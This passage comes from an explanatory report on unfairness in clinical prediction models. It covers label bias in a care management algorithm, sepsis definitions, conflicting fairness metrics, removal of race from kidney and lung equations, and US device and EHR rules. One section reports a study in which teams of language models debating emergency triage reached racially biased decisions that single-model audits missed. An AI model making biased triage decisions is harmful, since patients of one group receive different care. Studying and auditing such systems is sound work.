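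As a result, Black patients at the 97th percentile of predicted risk had 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a hospital that checked only the calibration of costs would have found almost nothing wrong. In the top 5% of predicted risk, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

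### What happened with a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. The middle columns give that group's share of all costs or illnesses in the population.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
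|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the predicted outcome from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The health system would be somewhat less able to find expensive patients, but only slightly less able to find those with avoidable costs, which the programme has the best chance of reducing.

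The study's more often quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which would not be available when making the prediction, so the increase from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

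Doctors did little to correct the algorithm. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from random enrollment among patients with similar scores. The study calls this a small correction, although by its own test the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

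The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The developer and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. At the time of the paper, the change was an experiment, and they hoped to use it to improve a later version of the product.

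Obermeyer discussed how far the industry has come since the study in KFF's health policy podcast *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026). Runquist, writing in November 2026, thinks health systems are still adopting AI faster than they build the governance needed to detect inequity.

Adding inputs to a model may not make up for a bad label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that an extra input can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the true outcome worse. Suppose a developer adds distance from the clinic to a model that predicts next year's spending as a proxy for sickness. Of two patients who spent the same last year, the one who lives further away is probably sicker, because patients who have trouble reaching care spend less when equally ill. But distance also tends to reduce next year's spending,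 so the model lowers that patient's score.

Their rule is to leave an input out if, among patients who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with a higher value of the label and a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the input enters the model linearly. Developers can measure the association with the label but often have no data on the true outcome, so they have to reason about how the label came about.

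Changing the label doesn't always change the racial mix of the cases. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions of sepsis, and Black patients made up between 8.1% and 8.7% of the cases under each. This is reassuring about the choice between those definitions, but it is weaker evidence that any of them is fair, because all three could miss patients in whom doctors never suspected sepsis.

### Labels that come late

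A label can also correctly identify who was ill but give the wrong time for when they became ill. In 2019 Mark Sendak, a data scientist at Duke, and Emily Sterrett, a paediatric emergency doctor, began work on a model to detect sepsis in children. Tradeoffs (2023), a health policy podcast, reports that Obermeyer's study had made them cautious. They spent a month defining sepsis by vital signs and laboratory tests because billing data were often incomplete. After each change, they checked that the model detected sepsis equally well in every racial and ethnic group. *Evaluation of a Digital Phenotype for the Early Recognition of Pediatric Sepsis*, by Prizant, Saleh and colleagues, applied Duke's definition to 28,399 hospital stays and found significantly higher mortality among children who met it, so the definition seems to identify seriously ill children.

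In late 2022, their colleague Ganga Moorthy showed them that Duke's doctors took longer to order blood tests for Hispanic children with sepsis than for white children. Tradeoffs reported a possible delay of one to two hours. Moorthy suspected that families were waiting for interpreters or that doctors were taking the children's illness less seriously. The definition of sepsis relied on test results, so a late test could make sepsis appear to start later than it did.

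Suppose sepsis begins at noon in two children, and a model learns to warn staff two hours before the recorded onset.

| | Tested promptly | Tested two hours later |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis begins | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| Recorded onset | 13:00 | 15:00 |
| Model's alert | 11:00 | 13:00 |
| Warning time in the hospital's statistics | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Alert compared with true onset | 1 hour before | 1 hour after |

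The hospital's statistics would show the same warning time for both children, so the Duke team's regular checks could have missed the problem. The model could treat the children differently only if it had an input that distinguished them, but the late test results could provide one.

After about two months of further analysis, the team found that their model did not predict sepsis later in Hispanic children. Sendak's best guess is that Duke had treated too few children with sepsis for the model to learn the delay. If so, a model trained on records from many hospitals could be more likely to learn it, and the larger dataset could make the model less fair.

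The Duke case shows how a delay could enter a model, but not that it did. Delays also occur elsewhere, and their effect on a model depends on their size. Rimawi, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Increased Time to Provider for Patients With a Non-English Language Preference*, studied 262,203 adult visits to an urban emergency department. The median wait to see a clinician was 11 minutes for patients who preferred English and 15 minutes for those whose triage note recorded another language. That four-minute difference alone would hardly change the recorded time of onset.

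### Whether a high score brings help or a burden

Even with perfect records, a model may predict higher risk for one group because that group really is at higher risk. Whether this is harmful depends on how the score is used. Black patients and patients on low incomes are more likely than others to be readmitted within 30 days. If a high readmission score leads to a home visit from a nurse, an accurate model will result in more visits for these groups, who are more likely to need them, and equalising the groups' average scores would take visits away from them. But if a nursing home used the same score to turn away patients who seemed likely to be expensive, it would turn away these groups more often.

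The direction of the harmful error changes too.

| | The group's scores are too low | The scores are accurate and the group's risk is higher | The group's scores are too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score brings help | The group misses help it needs | The group gets more help | The group gets some help it doesn't need, perhaps at others' expense |
| A high score brings a burden | The group avoids some of the burden | The group bears more of the burden | The group bears more than even its true risk would explain |

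The experts interviewed for *Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* (2022) drew the same distinction when asked about a hypothetical model for hepatitis C, which is curable but very expensive to treat. The disease disproportionately affects racial and ethnic minorities, while white patients are more likely to get treatment. Predicting which patients are most likely to become seriously ill, so that they can have the drugs first, could narrow that gap, but predicting high costs so that an insurer can limit access would probably widen it.

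A score used to direct help to patients can still be unfair if it accurately predicts the wrong thing, as the care management algorithm did. Wang and colleagues make this objection to four common readmission models. Readmission measures the use of hospital care, so a patient who needs to return but can't for lack of insurance or transport counts as a success. This can disadvantage a group even if its readmission rate is higher. Similarly, Black patients in Obermeyer's data had higher average costs than white patients ($8,442 compared with $7,540), but those costs still understated their needs because Black patients were much sicker.

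A model that predicts need accurately doesn't necessarily identify the patients who would benefit most from extra help. A nurse may be able to do more for someone whose diabetes is just getting out of control than for someone who already has several failing organs, yet care management programmes are based on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

Many scores can help or burden patients. A sepsis alert can get a patient antibiotics sooner, or expose someone without sepsis to unnecessary drugs. At St. Michael's, a high CHARTwatch score led to closer monitoring and a question about palliative care. Some patients welcome that question, but it would be harmful if staff took it as a reason to give up on treatment. Hospitals and clinics can also find new uses for a score after launch, as when a clinic that offers transport to likely no-shows starts double-booking them. A hospital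 should therefore review a model again before using its scores for a purpose it hasn't approved.

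## Measuring and correcting unfairness in a model in use

Even if a model predicts the right outcome and the hospital's records are reasonably complete for every group, the hospital still has to choose which measures to compare between groups. The same model can look fair on one measure and unfair on another.

### Why the measures conflict

A hypothetical model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in two groups of 1,000 patients each. The outcome occurs in 10% of the first group and 20% of the second.

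| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| False alarms | 90 | 80 |
| PPV | 47% | 67% |

The error rates are equal, but more than half of the alerts about the first group are false, compared with a third of those about the second. The hospital could raise the threshold for the first group until the PPVs match. If the model then flags 60 of that group's 100 patients who have the outcome, with 30 false alarms, the PPV is 67% in both groups, but the model misses 40% of the first group's cases and 20% of the second's.

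No choice of threshold or algorithm gets around this. In any group, the ratio of false alarms to true ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Per patient, there are FPR × (1 − p) false alarms and sensitivity × p true ones, where FPR is the false-alarm rate and p the outcome rate. Putting these together gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different outcome rates, their false-alarm rates must differ unless the model raises no false alarms. For example, if PPV is 67% and sensitivity is 80% in both groups, the false-alarm rate is 4.4% in a group with a 10% outcome rate and 10% in a group with a 20% outcome rate.

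Chouldechova (2017) derived this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. The company behind the score replied that a high rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims were true because the reoffending rates in the data differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

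Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. In a calibrated model, the average score in a group equals the group's outcome rate p. That average also combines x, the average score of patients who will not have the outcome, with y, the average score of those who will:

p = (1 − p) × x + p × y

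If x is 5% and y is 55%, this holds only when p is 10%. In a group with an outcome rate of 20%, the same x and y would give an average score of 15%, so the model would underestimate that group's risk. A model can therefore be calibrated in both groups and have the same x and y in both only if the groups have equal outcome rates or its predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is close to one of those two cases. Their proof also applies to a doctor who estimates risks without a computer.

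### Choosing a measure for the decision

Since a hospital can't equalise everything, it has to start from what the score sets off.

| What a high score leads to | What to compare first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A visit from the rapid response team | Sensitivity | A missed patient loses the chance of rescue |
| An invasive test, or refusal of a service | False-alarm rate | The harm falls on people flagged wrongly |
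| A conversation about a stated risk, for example before surgery | Calibration | Doctor and patient act on the number itself |
| A phone call that staff can dismiss | PPV | Staff learn to discount alerts that are usually false |
| A place in a programme, when the records may understate need | The share selected among equally ill patients | The other measures treat the recorded outcome as correct |

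The last row reflects a distinction made in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026), a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Most fairness metrics compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, so they assume those outcomes are an acceptable standard. Where the records reflect unequal access to care, Matos and colleagues think it is more appropriate to compare how often the model flags each group, if necessary among patients with similar illnesses.

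A review of 42 studies found 63 fairness metrics. Only 19 were designed for health care, and only one, the subgroup net benefit of Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, measured whether decisions based on the model would benefit patients. The review recommends comparing AUROCs between groups and including a separate calibration plot for each group whenever calibration is compared. It advises against comparing overall accuracy, which treats a missed patient and a false alarm as the same mistake. It also advises against equalised odds, which combines two error rates and so makes it hard to see which one differs.

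The reviewers would rather set a minimum acceptable performance for every group than aim for exact equality, since models naturally do better in some groups than in others. But a model could meet the minimum in every group and still miss far more patients in one than in another, so a hospital would also need to check the gap between groups.

### An audit of a model that prompts palliative care

Teeple, Chivers and colleagues (2023) audited a model meant to prompt palliative care consultations by estimating an inpatient's risk of dying within six months. Their paper, *Evaluating equity in performance*, used all 58,464 eligible adult encounters at three urban hospitals in 2017. The researchers were mostly at the University of Pennsylvania.

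| Measure | Black patients compared with non-Hispanic white patients (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5.1 percentage points higher (4.4 to 5.9) |
| False-alarm rate | 6.0 points lower (5.2 to 6.7) |
| Share of deaths missed | 4.9 points higher (2.3 to 7.8) |
| AUROC, calibration error and Brier score (an overall measure of error) | No consistent difference |

When the outcome is uncommon, accuracy mostly reflects false alarms, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model worked better for Black patients. If 10% of patients in each group die, a false-alarm rate 6 points lower means 54 fewer false alarms per 1,000 Black patients, while the model misses about five more deaths. It is therefore correct for 49 more patients per 1,000, close to the accuracy difference in the audit, even though more of the Black patients who might have wanted the consultation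 don't get it.

The pattern was similar for patients who were Hispanic, younger, on Medicaid or without recorded insurance, or living in poorer zip codes. Teeple and colleagues suspect that age is part of the reason. Age had the second-largest effect in the model, and Black patients were younger on average, so they tended to get lower scores.

This is not obviously a defect. Younger patients do have a lower risk of dying, and the model's calibration did not consistently differ between groups. The theorems predict unequal error rates for a calibrated model when risk is distributed differently between groups. The hospital still has to decide whether to accept them. If the consultation mainly helps patients, the missed deaths matter most and there is a case for a lower threshold. The audit could not settle this because it measured predictions and not what happened to patients after a consultation.

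### Gaps that broad categories hide

A comparison of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian patients can miss differences within those groups. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, used data from 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital where some patients had given a more specific identity, such as Korean or Cape Verdean. They tested five scores, including NEWS, in 26 specific groups. They had trained three of the scores, all regressions, to predict hospital admission, a critical outcome (death or a quick transfer to intensive care) and a return visit within 72 hours.

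In nine of 12 comparisons (four performance measures for each of the three outcomes), the performance of those three models varied more within the broad groups than between them. Predictions for all three outcomes were significantly worse for Brazilian patients, whom the hospital counted as white, than for white patients as a whole. Brazilian patients were admitted less often, and the model missed a larger share of their admissions.

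Model performance was not generally worse for small groups than for large ones. The specific groups differed in their symptoms, how often they had each outcome and how strongly a given symptom predicted it. Even the nurse's triage rating carried a different weight in different groups, which suggests that nurses may not assign it consistently. The study covers one emergency department, so results for Brazilian patients elsewhere might be quite different. Only about 20% of patients gave a specific identity, and 92% of white patients gave only the broad one.

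The same problem arises when a hospital checks race, sex and age separately. Matos and colleagues give the example of an 80-year-old Black woman, whose disadvantages may not appear in any of the three comparisons.

### Technical fixes and their costs

Developers can intervene before, during or after training, as *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* sets out. The most thorough fix is to change the label, the outcome the model is trained to predict. Doing so nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-ranked patients in Obermeyer's care management data, but it requires finding a better outcome, building a new model and validating it.

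Reweighting keeps the labels unchanged and makes patients from a small group count for more during training. If a dataset has 9,000 patients from one group and 1,000 from another, a weight of nine for each patient in the smaller group gives the two groups equal influence. But any unusual case among those 1,000 patients then also counts nine times. By the usual formula for weighted data, the model's estimates are about as precise as if it had been trained on 3,600 equally weighted patients instead of 10,000. Reweighting also can't correct for illness that doctors failed to record. A related method penalizes unequal error rates during training, usually with some loss of accuracy.

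A hospital can also recalibrate the predictions for one group only. This takes little work and doesn't affect the other group, but the software must use each patient's group to calculate the score. The groups' error rates will still differ if their outcome rates do.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise sensitivity. In the example with two groups of 1,000, returning the first group from the stricter threshold to the original one flags 80 more patients, of whom 20 (25%) have the outcome and 60 are false alarms. A patient in the second group with the same 25% risk may get no alert, which is hard to justify to that patient. The law may also forbid a threshold that depends on race.

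All of these methods can lead to levelling down, which Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues say often happens in practice. Liu and colleagues found that clinicians are rarely involved in attempts to make models fairer, so perhaps nobody asks whether the remaining errors matter.

The last fix is to remove race from the inputs. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of this change on UTICalc, which estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. Children that young can't give a urine sample on request, so a doctor has to insert a catheter. The calculator recommends doing so when the risk is at least 2%. The 2018 version estimated a lower risk for Black children than for other children with the same symptoms. The 2022 version dropped race and added the child's history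 of infections and the duration of the fever.

The gap in sensitivity between Black and other children narrowed significantly. Of the 112 Black children in the analysis, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and seven lost one. Of the 180 other children, eight gained one and 35 lost one. The researchers also estimated how good the resulting decisions were for the children, on a scale where higher is better. The average barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap between the groups on this scale fell from 0.015 to 0.007, but that change was not statistically significant.

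Anderson and colleagues conclude that a model's predictions can become fairer without its results becoming fairer. Their evidence is suggestive at best. The sample was small, the gap did shrink by more than half, and they valued each result by what an insurer or family would pay, which may not reflect how unpleasant a catheter is for a child.

### The kidney equation

The best-documented removal of race was from an equation that estimates current kidney function rather than the probability of an event. Healthy kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product, out of the blood. Measuring the filtration rate directly is awkward because someone has to infuse a chemical and track how fast the body clears it, so laboratories estimate the rate from the creatinine in a blood sample and the patient's age and sex. A low estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) means poor kidney function.

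For two decades the usual US equations also included race. One of them, MDRD, came from a study of 1,628 patients, 187 of them Black. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that study staff assigned each patient's race without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour. At the same measured kidney function, Black participants had higher blood creatinine on average, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* calls that explanation a misconception and a stereotype. The race term raised a Black patient's eGFR by 21.2% in MDRD and by 15.9% in its successor, CKD-EPI, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

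This mattered most for transplants. US patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a kidney only when their eGFR is 20 or lower, and waiting time is one of the main factors in who gets the next organ. The race term in CKD-EPI raised a Black patient's eGFR from 18 to 20.9, so that patient did not qualify until the figure without the term fell to about 17.3.

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force. It spent ten months comparing the alternatives on accuracy, consequences for care and four other criteria, as *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes. In 2021 it recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new version of CKD-EPI, refitted without race. From 27 July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list,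 banned equations with a race term.

The ban did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost, which could be months or years. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* sets out a second policy, in force from 5 January 2023, that gave every kidney programme a year to find these patients and backdate their waiting time. According to slides from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), the programme had to document a date when the patient's eGFR was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or lower without it.

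Many patients could not get the credit because they lacked the necessary laboratory records. At the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, this was true of 104 of the 274 Black patients eligible for a modification, while 109 received waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21. A patient who had seen few doctors before starting dialysis would have had little chance of finding an old blood test, so the remedy may have missed some of those with the worst access to care. Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings received a modification in the first year, according to the University of Colorado Anschutz medical campus.

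### What the kidney change achieved

HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues of 181,314 transplant candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time, totaling 51,061 years. The researchers compared transplant rates after the policy with the earlier trend. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began. Among all other candidates, the change was 0.6 per 1,000 and not statistically significant. Rates rose both for Black patients listed before dialysis and for those listed after starting it, according to the study team's statement from Mass General Brigham.

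Rates then declined slowly, by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings a month. A doctor quoted by HCPLive attributes the flattening to the policy being a one-time correction of past unfairness. But the rate fell equally fast among other candidates, so at least part of the decline probably has another cause.

Other patients did not lose out, because the total number of kidney transplants rose. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, counted 49,296 transplants in the two years before the ban on race terms and 54,621 in the two years after it. White patients received more transplants than before, although their share fell from 42.6% to 40.0%. The Black share rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. Black patients made up 31.1% of the candidates, so with a fixed number of kidneys, their gain would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for other patients.

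Li also found that the share of Black patients who joined the list before needing dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. Black patients' chance of getting a kidney from a deceased donor within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%, while that of white patients rose from 20.6% to 21.8%. These before-and-after figures are weaker evidence than Khazanchi's study because the two policies overlap and because Asian patients, who got no extra waiting time, had just as large an increase as Black patients, from 18.0% to 21.3%. Deaths on the waiting list fell in every group.

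Outside transplantation, the new equation moved many people between stages of kidney disease, which guide drug doses and referrals to specialists. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* compares the old and new equations in the US Military Health System. With the new equation, the number of Black adults with an eGFR between 45 and 59 rose from 2,574 to 4,488, and the number of other adults in that range fell from 16,416 to 11,109.

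Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects to this second effect. He cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose their diagnosis, and argues that the old equation led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured kidney function. His objection has some support. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the 2021 equation slightly overestimates kidney function in non-Black people and underestimates it in Black people, so removing the race term did not make the errors equal. But the old equation achieved its accuracy by applying a group average to every patient classed as Black, regardless of that person's muscle mass or ancestry.

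Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine could avoid the choice, but it requires an extra blood test. Cystatin C is another substance that the kidneys filter from the blood. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, an English study published in 2026, found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black than in white participants. It found no evidence that the accuracy of equations that included cystatin C differed between ethnic groups.

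### Lung function, where a lower result can help or harm

Lung function tests compare how much air a patient can blow out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older reference equations set a lower expected amount for Black patients. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single equation for everyone.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a Black patient blows out 2.6 litres. If the old equation predicted 3.0 litres, the result is 87% of the predicted value and looks normal. If the new single equation predicts 3.4, the same breath is 76%, which a doctor might treat as impaired. The patient may then get an earlier diagnosis or qualify for disability payments. But the same result could lead a surgeon to decide that the patient's lungs are too weak for an operation to remove a tumour, or an employer to turn the patient down for work as a firefighter.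 The effects are reversed for White patients, because the new equation predicts lower volumes for them than the old one did. Some lose a diagnosis or a payment, and others become eligible for surgery.

The kidney equation also had mixed effects, but a lower eGFR was clearly an advantage for transplant candidates. Lung results inform several different decisions, so removing race can help a patient in one and harm the same patient in another. A hospital that switches equations should review each cut-off that depends on the result. A surgeon deciding whether to operate could also use an exercise test, which shows more directly what the patient can tolerate.

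### Why hospitals find audits difficult

Auditors need to know which group each patient belongs to. Movva and colleagues cite research showing that race data in US health records are often wrong, incomplete or missing. These errors usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% in one group and 60% in another, and a fifth of the patients recorded in each group actually belong to the other. The hospital would calculate 76% and 64%, so a gap of 20 points would look like 12. Language data have similar problems. If registration staff enter English whenever they don't ask, some patients who need an interpreter will be counted in the English-speaking comparison group.

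Small numbers are an even harder problem to solve. The Boston study had 36 sepsis cases in its "multiracial or other" category. With that many cases, an observed sensitivity of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 76%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 60% and 70%, a hospital needs about 350 cases in each group. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, that means nearly 12,000 patients from each group. A small hospital may never reach this for any minority, and dividing patients into more specific groups makes it harder. Matos and colleagues found that researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics, so readers can't tell whether a gap is real or noise, or whether a reassuring result is based on too few patients. Hospitals could pool results with similar hospitals that run the same model, although differences between the hospitals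 might then hide a local problem.

A hospital that finds a gap may be unable to fix it, because most hospitals get models from their EHR vendor and many can't change the label, inputs or weights. They can usually set the threshold, and some products allow local training. They can also change what staff do after an alert, add a second check for patients the model tends to miss, ask the vendor for a correction or switch the model off. Adding a check is often the most practical option. At the hospitals in the palliative care audit, for example, doctors could also refer patients the model had not flagged.

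### When the parts pass and the whole system fails

An audit of a model can miss a gap that builds up over several steps. Suppose a hospital tolerates differences between groups of up to five percentage points at each step. Its model flags 80% of deteriorating patients in one group and 76% in another, and nurses respond to 90% of true alerts in the first group and 85% in the second. Both differences are within the limit, but a deteriorating patient gets a response 72% of the time in the first group and 65% in the second, a gap of more than seven points.

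AI systems that combine several models can have a less visible version of this problem. In *Disparity Laundering* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and Yang built teams of five copies of a language model to make triage decisions in 120 real emergency cases. The copies first answered separately, then read some of each other's answers in two rounds of debate, and a final step combined their answers into one decision. The researchers ran every case several times, changing only the stated race. They tested all 20 combinations of five language models and four patterns of communication. No hospital had deployed these experimental systems.

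A conventional audit would have found little wrong, because each model matched the real patients' triage levels about equally well for the Black and white versions. Yet in all 20 combinations, the Black version of the same patient received more urgent care on average. The gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 levels on a five-level scale, equivalent to at most about seven cases in 100 moving by one level. The gap was small, but it did not favour the white version in any of the 60 runs.

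Debate did not reliably remove the bias. In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black version a full level more urgent, and the two that had treated both versions alike then adopted the majority's ratings. Every model had at least one communication pattern in which the team's gap was at least as large as its members' gap when answering alone. That pattern differed between models, so a hospital could not have chosen a safe design in advance.

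The obvious fixes also failed. Telling the final step to be fair, or hiding every mention of race from it, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because race had already influenced the triage levels that the copies passed on. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Giving each copy a different racial version of the same patient worked better. When all five could read each other's answers, the gap between the copies shrank by 67% to 94%. But removing race from every copy's input eliminated the gap, with similar accuracy. Removing race is much easier when it appears as a single word, as it did here, than when a real record contains many clues to it.

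In Wang and colleagues' study, each model already favoured the Black version when it worked alone, so the study doesn't quite show that unbiased models can form a biased system. A test with matched versions would have revealed the bias in each model. The results for sex came closer, because the separate models showed no bias, but in one communication pattern a preference for ordering scans for men appeared during the debate. It had disappeared by the final decision, so no patient would have been treated differently.

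One recommended check is to run the complete system on matched versions of each patient's record and compare the final decisions. This would be a useful addition to a hospital's audits, especially for systems that read clinical notes, which may mention a patient's race or language. It can't replace a comparison of real outcomes between groups, though. The care management algorithm that Obermeyer studied did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score.

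## What the law requires of hospitals and developers

A hospital that finds a gap between patient groups also needs to know which remedies are legal. The United States has no single law on clinical prediction models. Device law applies to whoever makes a model, certification rules apply to the EHR vendor, and civil rights law applies to the hospital.

How much these laws require depends on what the model does. A hospital might run two models, for example. A sepsis alert scores inpatients every hour and messages a nurse when the risk is high. A readmission score helps staff choose which patients to phone or visit in the 30 days after they go home.

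### Is the model a medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress has exempted decision support software that meets four criteria, which the law firm Covington sets out in a review of the FDA's latest guidance. The table summarizes the criteria and gives the likely result for each model.

| To be exempt, the software must | Sepsis alert | Readmission score |
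|---|---|---|
| 1. Not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from a diagnostic or monitoring device | Passes if it uses vital signs that nurses chart, fails if it reads a continuous monitor | Passes |
| 2. Display or analyse medical information | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Fails | Unclear |
| 4. Let the professional review the basis for the recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Passes if it explains its inputs and method |

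The FDA issued guidance on how it interprets these criteria in 2022 and replaced it on 6 January 2026. In the new version, vital signs taken at separate moments generally don't count as a pattern under the first criterion, but continuous or streaming measurements do. An early warning system that uses charted vital signs can therefore meet that criterion, while software that analyses readings from a chest sensor like BioButton probably wouldn't.

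The sepsis alert fails the criteria mainly because it is time-critical. The FDA reasons that someone who has to act at once can't properly check a recommendation and may follow it out of automation bias. In 2022 the agency excluded urgent tools under the third criterion, and critics objected that the statute doesn't mention urgency. The 2026 guidance moves this reasoning to the fourth criterion. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the guidance's examples still treat time-critical software as failing both criteria, so the result for developers is the same. Covington notes that the FDA has never defined "time-critical".

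Because the sepsis alert is a device, a company generally needs FDA authorisation before selling it. The usual route, called 510(k) clearance, requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Clearance means that the FDA has reviewed the evidence, but it does not show how the model will perform on a particular hospital's patients.

The readmission score is harder to classify. The 2022 guidance counted any risk score for a specific disease as a "specific" output that failed the third criterion. The 2026 version drops that statement and gives examples of risk scores that fall under enforcement discretion, meaning that the software may legally be a device but the FDA chooses not to apply the rules to it. One example predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted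 an event in the next 24 hours, or used genetic variants of unproven relevance, it would need review. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody knows how far ahead a prediction must look to avoid review. Most early warning systems look ahead 24 hours or less, so they need review, but a 30-day readmission score probably doesn't.

Congress excluded administrative software from the definition of a medical device. The exclusion covers software for population health management and for predicting future use of care from past insurance claims. The care management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs from claims, so it seems to fall outside the FDA's remit.

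The other main change in 2026 is that the FDA won't enforce its device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA used to say that exempt software should offer a list of options, even when only one was appropriate. Now a tool could, for example, suggest one approved drug based on a patient's symptoms and history. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. The change does little for a sepsis alert that recommends starting fluids, because the decision is urgent and, as with the dialysis patient in Nevada, another treatment may be better.

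Lawyers disagree about how much the guidance changes. Covington sees no fundamental shift, while Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA is reading the exemption more broadly and is more willing not to enforce the rules. Enforcement discretion gives developers less security than a change in the law because the FDA can withdraw it. The agency issued the guidance without asking for public comment, and although its commissioner presented it as a policy on AI, the text never mentions AI. The FDA did ask for comments on generative AI in an August discussion paper (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

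### What the developer has to disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies EHR software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software for Medicare's interoperability programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had a certified EHR, according to the notice of proposed changes in the Federal Register (2025). ONC's requirements therefore reach nearly every hospital through its vendor.

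In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which added requirements for predictive tools (ONC, 2024). It defines these as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The sepsis alert and the readmission score both meet this definition. Vendors didn't have to offer such tools, but those that did had to give users enough information to judge whether the tools were fair, valid, effective and safe.

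From January 2025 that information consisted of 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them: who developed and funded the tool, what it predicts, its intended uses, the uses it isn't suitable for, and the data used to train and test it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal, adds known risks, validation results and plans for monitoring. The card also had to state whether the tool used demographic data or social determinants of health, such as housing. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from inside the EHR. Vendors also had to manage the risks of these tools.

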